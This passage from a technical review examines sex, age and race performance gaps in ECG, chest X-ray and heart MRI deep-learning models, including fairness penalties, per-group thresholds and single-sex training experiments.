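λ sets the weight given to fairness, as in the adversarial method that Straw and colleagues tried, but here the penalty applies directly to the gap.

Naeem gives one version for ECGs. For each diagnosis, it adds the gap in sensitivity between women and men to the gap in false positive rate. Sensitivity depends on a count of patients above a threshold, which doesn't change smoothly with the model's weights as training requires, so the formula instead uses the average scores of women and men who have the diagnosis. It also penalizes any difference in average score between all women and all men. This second penalty is questionable, because it pushes the model to predict disease equally often in both sexes even when it is more common in one.

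Small groups make the penalty unreliable. Naeem's program calculates it on batches of 64 recordings, and only about 12% of PTB-XL recordings show thickened heart muscle. A batch would contain about four women with that diagnosis, so the estimated gap would vary widely between batches. Naeem reports a very small sex gap after training, but the figures are hard to trust because the paper lists 9,514 normal recordings in a test set of 3,226.

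The choice of measure matters as much in training as in testing. In the invented example, a developer could equalize accuracy by making the algorithm classify only 40 of the women's normal recordings correctly instead of 48. Accuracy would then be 61% for both sexes, but the women's Challenge Score would drop from 0.35 to 0.15 and the results for men would not improve. We can't tell from the modest loss of performance in the real experiment whether the disadvantaged groups improved or the others got worse.

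Reza Sameni, who co-authored the study, proposes a second approach in *Bias, Equity, and Reality*, a Mayo Clinic podcast episode. He expects a vote among independently built algorithms to be less biased than any single one, provided their designs differ enough. Reyna and colleagues tested a vote among ten algorithms that required four to agree on a diagnosis. It scored 0.60 on two-lead ECGs, compared with 0.58 for the best single algorithm. These overall scores don't show whether voting narrowed the gaps by sex or age.

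## Why a Stanford heart failure model does worse in older patients

AUROC fell by about 1% per decade of age across the 56 Challenge algorithms. In *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (2023), Kaur, Hughes and colleagues report a much steeper fall in a network that predicts heart failure, even though more than half of their patients were 60 or older. They also tried to close the gap by retraining the network in several ways and by giving each group its own threshold.

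### The model and its results

The network uses an ECG to estimate the chance that a patient will develop heart failure within five years. Doctors at Stanford's hospital ordered the ECGs between 2008 and 2018, and the diagnoses came from health records. The team left out patients who already had heart failure. They trained five networks on overlapping parts of the data, averaged their predictions and tested the result on 160,312 ECGs.

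The published paper includes 326,518 patient encounters and 59,817 new cases of heart failure. The breakdowns below come from an earlier preprint, which includes 290,252 patients, 49.7% of them women, and 50,956 cases. The main results did not change between versions, and the AUROCs by age that Mihan and colleagues quote from the published paper match those in the preprint.

The model performed almost equally well for women and men, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. Performance differed far more by age, with an AUROC of 0.80 in patients aged 0 to 40 and 0.66 in those over 80. The confidence intervals were only one or two points wide, so chance can't explain the age difference.

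### Older patients were not scarce

| Age | Patients | Share of all patients | Developed heart failure | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 42,433 | 14.6% | 3,700 (8.7%) | 38,733 |
| 40–60 | 95,456 | 32.9% | 11,532 (12.1%) | 83,924 |
| 60–80 | 119,537 | 41.2% | 24,058 (20.1%) | 95,479 |
| 80 and over | 32,808 | 11.3% | 11,665 (35.6%) | 21,143 |

Kaur and colleagues say their training data leaned towards older patients. That is true of people over 60, but patients aged 80 and over were the smallest of the four age groups. They still had three times as many cases of heart failure as the under-40s. If the training set had a similar mix, it contained far more examples of future heart failure in the oldest group than in the youngest, yet the network did worse on the oldest.

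About 21,000 of the over-80s stayed free of heart failure, compared with 39,000 people in the youngest group. This shortage could have hurt the model's performance somewhat, but 21,000 is still a large number, so the shortage seems unlikely to explain a drop from 0.80 to 0.66. The team would have needed a learning curve for the over-80s to rule it out completely.

The percentages in the table overstate the risk of heart failure because patients without it counted only after at least five years of follow-up, while a patient diagnosed after two years counted as a case straight away. This left out people who moved away and, it seems, those who died of something else within five years. These exclusions matter most for the over-80s. If the frailest patients without heart failure died and were left out, the rest were healthier than is typical for their age, and the model might do even worse on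 a typical group of over-80s.

### Two overlapping curves

Kaur and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that healthy and diseased ECGs differ more obviously in younger patients. Most 30-year-olds have normal ECGs, so signs of early heart disease stand out. At 85, low voltages, flat T waves and slow conduction are common whether or not the patient will develop heart failure.

This is a difference in case mix, meaning how severe the disease is among a group's patients and how healthy its disease-free patients are. Case mix can lower a group's AUROC even when the model uses every ECG as well as possible.

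Two bell curves show how large the change is. Suppose the scores of patients who stay free of heart failure form one curve, and the scores of those who develop it form another of the same width, further to the right. Let d be the distance between the peaks, in standard deviations. Now draw one score from each curve and subtract the first from the second. The difference is d on average. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up (1 + 1 = 2). AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

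AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Solving for d gives √2 × 0.842 = 1.19 for an AUROC of 0.80, and √2 × 0.412 = 0.58 for an AUROC of 0.66. The separation halves. By the same formula it is 1.09 for women and 1.04 for men.

| | Ages 0–40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Separation, d | 1.19 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of the two curves | 55% | 77% |
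| Sensitivity when specificity is 80% | 64% | 40% |

The last row shows what the gap means in practice. If a hospital accepted false alarms in one in five healthy patients in each age group, the model would catch almost two-thirds of future heart failure cases in young patients and two-fifths in very old patients.

The formula doesn't show which curve moved. If disease-free patients' scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations with age and future patients' scores didn't change, d would fall from 1.19 to 0.58. The same would happen if future patients' scores fell by that much instead, because heart failure left fainter signs in old age. Both curves could also have widened.

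The network may also have used age as a shortcut, which would help it more in the youngest group, where ages span 40 years, than in patients over 80.

### Disease-free patients who are not healthy

As direct support for their explanation, Kaur and colleagues show that the scores of patients who later developed heart failure and those who did not overlapped more at older ages in every racial group. This is weak evidence, because more overlap is the same result as lower AUROC, and a badly trained model would also produce it. The paper also includes the ECG of a White woman over 80, with low voltages and flat T waves, who received a high score but never developed heart failure.

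Better evidence comes from Ozek and colleagues' model for low ejection fraction, whose specificity was 17 percentage points lower in patients over 75 than in those under 60. Many of the 708 patients it wrongly flagged had heart disease, but not the low ejection fraction it was trained to detect. More than half (55%) had a diagnosis of heart failure, compared with 25% of the patients it correctly cleared, and about half had the form of heart failure in which the ejection fraction is normal. Their average ejection fraction was 58%, so most were not just above the 40% cut-off.

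The published figures imply a specificity of 66% among patients with a heart failure diagnosis and 88% among those without one. Suppose that 15% of the disease-free patients under 60 had such a diagnosis and 45% of those over 75 did. These two shares are invented, because Ozek and colleagues don't give diagnoses by age. Specificity would then be

under 60: 0.15 × 66% + 0.85 × 88% = 85%

over 75: 0.45 × 66% + 0.55 × 88% = 78%.

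In this example, the model performs the same at every age for each kind of patient, but specificity still drops by about seven points, or two-fifths of the real gap. Atrial fibrillation also lowered specificity and becomes more common with age, so it could add to the drop.

### Retraining did not help

The Stanford team first trained and tested a separate network for each age group, but the performance gap between younger and older patients remained. On its face, this suggests that the gap did not come from fitting a single network mostly to younger patients.

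But the separate networks also had much less data. One trained only on the over-80s would have had about a ninth of the patients. Learning patterns specific to older patients' ECGs might have helped it, but losing the data from younger patients might have cancelled the benefit. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A fairer test would compare the over-80s network with one trained on the same number of patients of all ages.

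Next, they gave the network each patient's age, sex and race, separately and together. In early fusion, they added this information as an extra channel beside the twelve ECG leads, coding sex, for instance, as 0 for men and 1 for women. In late fusion, the network first reduced the ECG to a short list of numbers, and they added the patient's details to that list before the final layers. Neither method significantly improved AUROC in any group defined by race and age.

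Giving the model patients' ages added little, as expected, because networks can already estimate age from an ECG. Pfohl and colleagues show that when a model can infer group membership from its other inputs, the best possible models with and without the group label behave almost identically. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show whether the gap comes from poor training or a limit of the ECG.

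The team tried balancing the training data once, by race. They cut the four largest racial groups to the size of the smallest, Black patients, who made up 4% of the total. They hoped to raise the AUROC for Black patients under 40, which was 0.69, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for other racial groups of that age, but it did not improve. The result is hard to interpret because balancing also left much less training data, as in the experiment with separate networks. No experiment balanced the age groups or added older patients.

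### A threshold for each group

Changing the threshold worked better, according to the paper. The team divided the patients into 32 groups by race, sex and age, and chose the threshold that gave each group the highest F-measure, the combination of precision and recall from the 2021 Challenge. These thresholds ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, whereas a single threshold for everyone would have been 0.20.

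Black women under 40 gained the most. Lowering their threshold to 0.15 raised the F-measure by 0.11 and the share of future cases detected by 21 percentage points. This group had only 61 such cases, so the gain amounts to about 13 more women detected. The predictive value also rose by three points, which is unusual when a threshold drops and may be due to chance. The team also appears to have chosen the thresholds on the same patients it used to measure the gains, which would exaggerate them, especially in small groups.

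Patients over 80 saw almost no benefit. The F-measure was unchanged to two decimal places in seven of their eight groups. The exception was Black men, with 48 cases among 96 patients. The "substantial improvements in F1-scores" reported in the abstract therefore do not narrow the largest gap in the study.

The bell curves help explain this. The heart failure rate in patients over 80 is 35.6%, so flagging all of them without looking at an ECG would give an F-measure of 0.53. The best threshold on curves separated by 0.58 gives 0.55, so moving the threshold can hardly help. In patients under 40, flagging everyone gives 0.16 and the best threshold gives 0.37.

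The F-measure can also stay the same when a new threshold detects more cases but makes a larger share of alarms false. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 for White women over 80 raised the share of future cases detected by 11 percentage points, or about 240 women, and lowered the predictive value by 3 points. Some doctors would accept that tradeoff. Kaur and colleagues recognize that finding cases may matter more than avoiding false alarms, and they advise users to choose their own weights for the two.

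The model may also have been poorly calibrated for patients over 80. When scores are calibrated, the threshold that gives the best F-measure is half of that F-measure. Given how common heart failure was among patients over 80, their threshold should have been at least 0.24 in every group. The actual thresholds were all 0.20 or lower, so the model probably underestimated their risk. Recalibrating the scores would correct this. The paper shows calibration by race and sex but not by age.

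Changing the threshold cannot improve how well a model ranks patients. With the bell curves, a hospital could change the threshold for patients over 80 to raise sensitivity from 40% to the young group's 64%, but specificity would fall from 80% to 59%.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) audited models that estimated who had already had a heart attack from 442,067 adults' answers to a US health survey. The models used no ECGs. The team first set one threshold to catch about 85% of cases, then gave each group its own threshold so that all groups would have similar sensitivity.

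| Thresholds | Overall sensitivity | Specificity | Gap in sensitivity | Gap in predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for both sexes | 85% | 68% | 13 points | 4 points |
| One for each sex | 85% | 66% | 1 point | 7 points |
| One for all ages | 84% | 68% | 60 points | 2 points |
| One for each age group | 84% | 56% | 7 points | 15 points |

Equalizing the model's performance between the sexes involved little trade-off. Equalizing it across age groups cut the sensitivity gap from 0.60 to 0.07, but specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.56. In a test set of 88,413 people, that meant about 10,400 more false alarms and about 15 more heart attacks detected. Thresholds of this kind mostly change which patients the model finds. Here they probably favoured younger people, because heart attacks are concentrated in old age and the model knew each person's age. The gap in positive predictive value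 between age groups also grew from 2 to 15 points, so the chance that a positive result was correct depended more on age.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Kaur and colleagues were not trying to equalize sensitivity. To reduce false alarms, they set thresholds for the Stanford model that lowered sensitivity in some groups, including Asian men under 40.

### The age pattern in other models

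Elias and colleagues (2022) tested a neural network that detects leaking and narrowed heart valves on 77,163 patients at three New York hospitals. According to Mihan and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.81 for patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 for those 81 and older. Because this model detected existing disease, the difficulty of predicting an older person's health over five years can't fully explain such gaps.

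AUROC fell with age in the 2026 model by Ozek and colleagues, but barely changed in the one Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*. The latter first estimates the probability of each of 71 standard ECG diagnoses, such as a conduction fault or an old heart attack. A set of decision trees then combines these probabilities into one score for an ejection fraction of 45% or less. AUROC was 0.874 at ages 18 to 59 and 0.873 at 80 and over, although patients in the older group supplied only 12.5% of the training ECGs.

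He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision*, describe a steady decline in performance with age across most conditions and attribute it to conduction delays and atrial fibrillation. Their table gives little support for a steady decline, because none of its five measures falls at every step across the four age groups. AUROC for a weak left ventricle rises from 0.912 under 50 to 0.961 at ages 65 to 74, then drops to 0.855 (confidence interval 0.685 to 0.978) in the oldest group.

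The table below adds the outside test of the smaller EchoNext model. The last column applies the bell-curve formula to each pair of AUROCs.

| Study | Condition | Youngest group | Oldest group | Fall in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | Heart failure within five years | 0.80 (0–40) | 0.66 (over 80) | 0.61 |
| Ozek and colleagues | Ejection fraction 40% or less | 0.918 (under 60) | 0.850 (over 75) | 0.50 |
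| Elias and colleagues | Valve disease | 0.81 (18–60) | 0.73 (81 and over) | 0.37 |
| Smaller EchoNext model | Structural heart disease | 0.773 (under 65) | 0.732 (80 and over) | 0.18 |
| He and colleagues | Structural heart disease | 0.683 (under 50) | 0.677 (75 and over) | 0.02 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ejection fraction 45% or less | 0.874 (18–59) | 0.873 (80 and over) | 0.01 |

The two models for low ejection fraction have similar AUROCs in the oldest patients and differ mainly in the young, where Ozek and colleagues' model scored much higher. Case mix could explain this. Zhou and colleagues' test patients came from a New York teaching hospital, and 13.6% of those under 60 had a low ejection fraction, compared with 8.2% in the other study. If many of the rest also had heart problems, the hospital's young patients would have been nearly as hard to classify as its old ones. This is a guess,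 since the studies also differed in their models and cut-offs.

Ozek and colleagues' model had the lowest specificity but the highest sensitivity in the oldest group. Based on bell curves fitted to their results, raising the threshold for this group until sensitivity fell from 86.6% to 80.0%, the same as in under-60s, would raise specificity from 72.3% to about 80%. That would still be about nine points below the under-60s' 89.3%, because the model separates cases from non-cases less well in older patients, which changing the threshold can't fix.

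Some developers avoid the problem by leaving out the oldest patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECG Analysis to Predict Incident Heart Failure* (2026) presents a network with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 in three Boston-area test sets. This is well above Stanford's, but it doesn't show which network is better, because the patients differed. Everyone in the Boston test sets was between 30 and 79, while people aged 80 and over accounted for 23% of new heart failure cases in the Stanford data. The Boston patients were also at much lower risk. About 5% developed heart failure in ten years, compared with roughly 18% in five years at Stanford.

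### When an age gap is unfair

Kaur and colleagues define bias as any significant difference in AUROC between groups. By that definition, their model is biased against older patients, and Mihan and colleagues cite both it and the valve model as examples of AI bias. Pfohl and colleagues reject the definition. Even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, will usually perform differently in groups whose patients differ, and the gap in AUROC then reflects the patients and the test.

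Pfohl and colleagues' argument is mathematically convincing, but it applies only to the best possible model, and nobody knows how close the Stanford network is to that. They admit that their method, which reweights patients to make groups comparable, can't always distinguish a poor model from real differences between groups, and even a model that has learned almost nothing can pass.

Running a better model on the same patients can show whether some of the errors are avoidable. Zhou and colleagues compared a new system with the New York hospital's own baseline model. On the same ECGs from 846 people aged 80 and over, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.835 and the new system 0.873. For patients under 60, the figures were 0.852 and 0.874. So at least some of the baseline's errors in the very old were avoidable. The new system had also learned from several other ECG collections, so the improvement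 could come from more data, a better design or both. No one has published a second model's results on the Stanford patients, so it is unclear whether the Stanford figure of 0.66 is close to the limit of what an ECG can show about an 85-year-old's next five years.

A performance gap is unfair if a better model or more data could remove it and developers knowingly leave it in place. The same is true of a gap caused by bad labels. If doctors attribute an older patient's breathlessness to age and never record heart failure, a correct prediction of heart failure counts as a false positive and lowers the AUROC. Kaur and colleagues discuss missed diagnoses in women and Black patients but not in older patients.

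If the gap comes from the ECG itself, the question is whether to use the model for older patients at all, which depends on the errors they would face. With Ozek and colleagues' model, about 24% of positive results are correct in patients over 75, compared with 40% in those under 60, so older patients would have more needless scans but fewer missed diagnoses. Many might prefer that balance, since an echocardiogram is safe.

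The case for using the Stanford model is weaker in the very old. Suppose a clinic monitors anyone whose five-year risk of heart failure is above 10%. If the model's scores were perfectly calibrated, the bell curves and the study's heart failure rates imply that it would clear about three-quarters of the under-40s who stay free of heart failure, but fewer than 1% of such patients over 80. The clinic would lose almost nothing by skipping the model for everyone over 80 and monitoring them all, or sending them all for a blood test or an echocardiogram.

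## What happens when a model is trained on one sex only

The PhysioNet and Stanford studies compared groups of patients without changing how many women or older people the models learned from. Other researchers have trained the same network several times on different mixes of women and men, including one sex alone. In the largest experiment of this kind with ECGs, a network that learned a disease only from men did not do clearly worse on women, although it should have if a shortage of women in the training data harms them. Results for chest X-rays and heart scans are mixed.

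### Why researchers change the ratio on purpose

Comparing models that have already been trained can't isolate the effect of the sex ratio. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers three public X-ray collections. Models performed better for men in all three, and the gap was smaller in the two collections with more even numbers of women and men. This is consistent with a shortage of women in the data causing the gap, but the collections also differ in their hospitals, patients and labels, any of which could produce the same pattern.

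An experiment avoids the problem by drawing every training set from one pool of patients and changing only the share of women. Three other things have to stay the same:

- The number of records. Deleting the women leaves less data, which can make a model worse for everyone.
- The number of patients with the disease. A low ejection fraction was almost twice as common in men as in women in Ozek and colleagues' data, so 10,000 men would supply almost twice as many cases as 10,000 women.
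- The test set. Every version of the model has to face the same women and the same men.

### The chest X-ray experiment

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) is a major source of the expectation that an imbalanced dataset produces a biased model. The team trained networks to recognize 14 chest diseases on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. They kept the number of images constant, gave the men's and women's sets equal numbers of cases of each disease, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits.

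AUROC fell for whichever sex was missing from the training data. When only a quarter of the images came from one sex, its average AUROC was still significantly lower than with balanced data. But balanced data worked about as well for women as data from women alone, so men's images could apparently replace half of the women's images, though not all of them. The pattern held for three network designs and in a second dataset, CheXpert. The researchers urged regulators to include gender balance in their recommendations.

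Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, but chose the images differently. Some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 X-rays, so a few people could dominate the training. The team kept one image per patient, preferably one labeled with a disease, because the "no finding" label was often wrong.

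The sex ratio of the training data still affected the results, strongly for some diseases, but networks often did better on one sex whatever the ratio. For a collapsed lung, networks trained on NIH images did better on men even when they had been trained only on women. In CheXpert, networks did better on women. Networks trained on either collection showed a large gap between the sexes only when tested on NIH images, which suggests that something in those images or their labels causes the gap.

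One popular explanation for the gap was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs, a problem that also affects radiologists, according to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024). Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, and the gap remained. Their experiment isn't an exact repeat of the earlier one, because they let disease rates differ between women and men, as the rates do in real patients.

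### Men's ECGs alone, women's ECGs alone

In the main experiment with ECGs, Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues trained a network in two stages. They published the results in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health* in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*. Four of the twelve authors work for the company Carelog.

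The first stage, pretraining, used 983,200 unlabeled ECGs, so the network learned what ECGs look like but not which patients were ill. The training program cut each ECG into 600 pieces, each a fifth of a second from one lead, and hid 450 of them. The network had to predict the hidden pieces from the rest, and the loss was the average distance between its predictions and the real trace.

In the second stage, the team used one ECG from each of 44,815 patients at three US health systems, paired with an echocardiogram from within 30 days. The label was an ejection fraction below 40%. The team trained one version of the model on men, one on women and one on a mix that was 48% female, using the same number of ECGs for each. They tested all three on the same 4,300 women and 4,663 men.

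| Second-stage training data | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | AUPRC, women | AUPRC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.452 | 0.623 |
| Women only | 0.864 | 0.858 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Both sexes | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.433 | 0.596 |

The network performed better on women when trained only on men than when trained only on women. If its scores follow bell curves like those used for the Stanford model, then at 80% specificity the men-only version would detect about 80% of ill women and 82% of ill men. The women-only version would detect 76% of ill women and 75% of ill men. AUPRC is lower for women in every row, which is expected when fewer women have the disease.

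Women did best when the second stage left them out. A shortage of women can't explain this, but the number of cases of low ejection fraction might. In the whole study, 10.4% of patients had a low ejection fraction. If the ratio between the sexes was the same as in Ozek and colleagues' data, about 13% of the men and 7% of the women had one, so the men's training set would have held almost twice as many cases. Hsieh and colleagues equalized the number of ECGs between the sexes, but unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, they don't describe equalizing the number of cases.

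Training on patients of the same sex may still give a small advantage. Switching the training data from women's ECGs to men's raised AUROC by 0.033 for men but only 0.018 for women. If extra cases helped both sexes equally, the remaining 0.015 would come from what the network learned specifically about men's ECGs, though a difference that small could also be due to chance.

The published confidence intervals make the results look more precise than they are. For the model trained only on women and tested on women, the AUROC interval is 0.862 to 0.867. The test set probably included only about 300 women with a low ejection fraction, and for that number the standard formula for AUROC uncertainty gives an interval about 0.05 wide rather than 0.005. The published intervals may reflect variation between training runs rather than between patients.

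The team also ran a parallel experiment on race, with a test set of the same size and apparently the same patients. The version trained on everyone had an AUROC between 0.910 and 0.925 in every racial group. A network that performs that well in every racial group should also score about 0.91 for women and for men, but the mixed version in the sex experiment scored 0.875 for women and 0.880 for men. The two experiments must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain, and the discrepancy is about as large as the biggest effect of the sex ratio.

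AUROC ranged from 0.823 to 0.917 across the sex experiments on EchoNext's public dataset, which comes from another hospital. That range is almost three times as wide as in the original test, so the evidence for equal performance is weaker outside the three health systems.

### The women in the pretraining data

Only the second stage of training was limited to men. The pretraining ECGs came from CODE-15, a MIMIC-IV collection and the 2020 PhysioNet Challenge. Women supplied about 60% of the recordings in CODE-15's parent archive and 49% of those in MIMIC-IV-ECG, so roughly half a million of the pretraining ECGs were probably from women. The network had already learned the features of women's ECGs, and it needed the men's labels only to learn which patterns indicate a weak heart.

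The experiment therefore tested a shortage of labeled ECGs from women, not a complete absence of women's ECGs. This is still useful because unlabeled ECGs are plentiful, while the echocardiograms used to label them are expensive. Hsieh and colleagues attribute the even results to the scale and diversity of the pretraining. But they did not train a network without pretraining for comparison, so the men-only version might have done just as well on women without it.

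Another study, *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?*, did include networks without pretraining. Its networks predicted heart failure in 187,694 patients who had high blood pressure or a previous heart attack, 48.6% of them women. One network was pretrained on about 1.5 million unlabeled ECGs, a second had the same design but started from random weights, and a third was much smaller and also trained from scratch. The measure was the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who develops heart failure sooner.

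The C-index differed between women and men by less than 0.009 in all three networks, so there was little difference for pretraining to reduce. The data were 78% White, and the largest gap between racial groups was 0.028 with pretraining, 0.055 for the same design without it and 0.050 for the small network. The small network was still the most accurate overall, at 0.800 compared with 0.791 and 0.789 for the other two.

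The models weren't compared on entirely equal terms, because the pretrained network stayed frozen while the others were fully trained. The researchers also didn't vary the sex ratio. The study therefore shows that a model can have small sex gaps without pretraining when the data are balanced, but not how a network trained from scratch on men alone would perform.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, propose a way to predict when the mix of groups in the training data will matter. They trained networks on chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits, varying a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps while holding the total constant. Accuracy hardly changed for some groups but depended strongly on their share for others.

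Their explanation concerns the list of numbers that a network computes from each input just before its final layer. If these lists look alike for women and men with the same diagnosis, a final layer that has learned from men will also work for women. Let ε be the largest difference between the sexes in the probability that a patient's list falls in any given region, among patients with the same diagnosis. For two models that differ only in their final layer, they prove that

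change in women's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

where both changes are absolute. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one percentage point, women's accuracy can change by at most five points.

The formula probably guarantees nothing for ECGs. Strodthoff and colleagues' network could identify a patient's sex from an ECG with an AUROC of about 0.92. Assuming bell curves, that corresponds to an ε of almost 0.7, which puts the limit on the change in accuracy above 100 percentage points. But a large ε doesn't prove that the mix of sexes in the training data matters, because a network can encode a patient's sex without using it to detect a weak heart. That would fit the results of Hsieh and colleagues.

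Alloula and colleagues found that the effect of the mix of training data was up to ten times as large when they trained the whole network as when they retrained only the final layer. Reassuring results from retraining only the final layer may therefore not apply to a hospital that trains the whole network on mostly men's ECGs.

### Equal AUROC, unequal errors

Hsieh and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity by race but not by sex, so their results don't show whether the men-only version misses more women at a given threshold.

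Suppose that 13% of men and 7% of women have a low ejection fraction and that the ECG signs are equally informative in both. A network trained on men learns the men's disease rate and overstates women's risk. A woman whose true risk is 10% gets a score of 18%. If the hospital orders a scan at 15%, the bell curves give these results for women:

| Scores calibrated for | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
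|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.882 | 63% | 91% |
| Men | 0.882 | 77% | 83% |

In this example, a hospital using a network trained only on men finds more of the ill women but gives almost twice as many healthy women an unnecessary scan. A network trained only on women would understate men's risk and miss more ill men. Real ECGs could shift the scores in other ways, since women's lower voltages and longer QTc might cause errors in a network trained only on men.

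Van der Zalm (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness in ECG analysis*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, examined calibration directly, varying both the sex ratio in the training data and how common the outcome was in each sex. AUROC stayed fairly similar for women and men even with severe imbalance, but calibration differed more between them when the outcome was more common in one sex. Balanced data did not guarantee equal performance. A student thesis carries less weight than a journal article, but these results agree with the arithmetic above.

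Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that equal AUROC doesn't rule out unequal calibration or error rates, but still suggest that rules requiring strict demographic balance could be "supplemented or reconsidered". Their evidence on sex doesn't support relaxing those rules, because a regulator would need to know how many ill women and ill men each version of the model misses.

### A weak heart may be an easy test

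A low ejection fraction may also be one of the conditions for which sex matters least. When He and colleagues tested a single-lead model on several heart problems, its results for women and men were almost identical for low ejection fraction but not for the others.

| Condition | AUROC, women | AUROC, men |
|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 0.817 | 0.862 |
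| Fluid around the heart | 0.708 | 0.773 |
| Widened aorta | 0.685 | 0.655 |

The confidence intervals for women and men overlap in every row, so the gaps could be due to chance, and the gap in the last row favours women. The researchers also didn't vary the sex ratio. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that a result for weak hearts applies to other conditions, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against extending their result to atrial fibrillation or the size of the heart's chambers. Thickened heart muscle would be a tougher test of single-sex training, because doctors look for it using ECG voltages, which are lower in women.

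### Heart MRI scans

Researchers at King's College London have run similar experiments on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the heart. Their networks trace the outlines of the ventricles and the heart muscle, which doctors use to calculate the ejection fraction. The usual measure is the Dice score, which compares the area A that an expert marked with the area B that the network marked:

Dice = 2 × (overlap of A and B) / (A + B).

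It is 0 when the areas don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly.

*Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) used scans from 5,903 people in UK Biobank, which has about as many women as men but is mostly White. The average score was nearly the same for women (0.871) and men (0.870), but higher for White people (0.935) than for Black people (0.859). The paper attributed the racial gap to the imbalance in the data.

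To test this, they trained another network on equal numbers of people from six racial groups, also balanced by sex. The racial gap almost disappeared, but scores fell for every group. The average fell from 0.877 to 0.803, and the score for Black people fell from 0.859 to 0.798. The balanced set had 417 people for training instead of 4,723, so the experiment changed the amount of data as well as the mix.

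Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic study of race and sex bias in CNN-based cardiac MR segmentation*, kept every training set at 176 people. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% and kept each sex half Black and half White. The median score for women was 0.955 when the network was trained only on men and 0.959 when it was trained only on women. Race had a much larger effect. In a separate experiment, the score for Black people rose from 0.924 with no Black people in the training data to 0.956 when they made up a quarter of it.

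The test set had only 42 women, which may have been too few to detect a modest sex gap. The network also consistently underestimated the volume of women's right ventricles at the end of a heartbeat, an error that did not show up in the Dice score.

A year later, the team repeated the experiment with four kinds of network and matched the groups by age (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2023, *An investigation into the impact of deep learning model choice*). They again found no significant sex gap with the original design, nnU-Net. The other three did significantly better on men, both when men were in the majority and when the sexes were balanced. The largest gap was 0.042, in a simpler design called U-Net.

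Increasing the share of women in the training data closed the gaps, but women's scores improved in only one of the three models, DeepLabv3+. Women's scores fell slightly in U-Net and hardly changed in Swin-Unet, while men's scores fell more in both. The paper's conclusion that more data from a scarce group raises that group's scores fits the race results much better than the sex results.

The racial gap may come mainly from parts of the image outside the heart. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias in AI-based cine CMR segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell Black people from White people by their scans. Its accuracy was 96% with the full image but only 55% when the image was cropped to the heart. Much of the difference between the two groups' scans was in body fat and image artifacts. Cropping the training images also reduced the racial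 gap in Dice scores but didn't eliminate it.

### Age

Neither the ECG nor the MRI experiments varied the share of older patients. Alloula and colleagues did so with chest X-rays, and their network was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the final stage of training included any. But the network had already been trained on a random sample of the whole collection, which included older patients, just as the ECG pretraining data included women.

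## How many patients a fairness conclusion needs: aortic stenosis models at Tufts

The first heart MRI experiment to vary the sex ratio was limited by a test set with only 42 women. Feeney, Williams and colleagues at Tufts University in Massachusetts had the same problem with echocardiograms. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), they checked who was in six open datasets and compared two published models' results for women and men in one of them. They concluded that they had too little evidence to call either model valid for both sexes. Simple arithmetic shows how far short they were and how many patients a firm answer would need.

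### Who is in the six datasets

| Dataset | Patients | Women | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMED-2 (Tufts) | 577 | 42% | 70.9 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECHO (Boston) | 4,579 | 52% | 65.0 |
| EchoNet-LVH, Stanford, two camera views | 12,001 and 8,084 | 54% and 52% | 61.6 and 69.1 |
| EchoNet-LVH, Cedars-Sinai, two camera views | 1,309 and 2,351 | 38% and 31% | 62.8 and 69.6 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 10,030 | 49% | 68 |
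| Unity (UK) | 2,256 | 47% | 62 (median) |

Most of these collections are close to balanced by sex, but TMED-2 and the patients from Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, are not. Unity has no recorded sex for 12% of its patients, and women are a slight majority of the rest. The sixth dataset, CAMUS, came without its patients' sex or age. Feeney and colleagues had to find the figures for TMED-2 in hospital records, and those for MIMIC-IV-ECHO by linking the scans to a separate clinical database.

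### Two models, about fifty women

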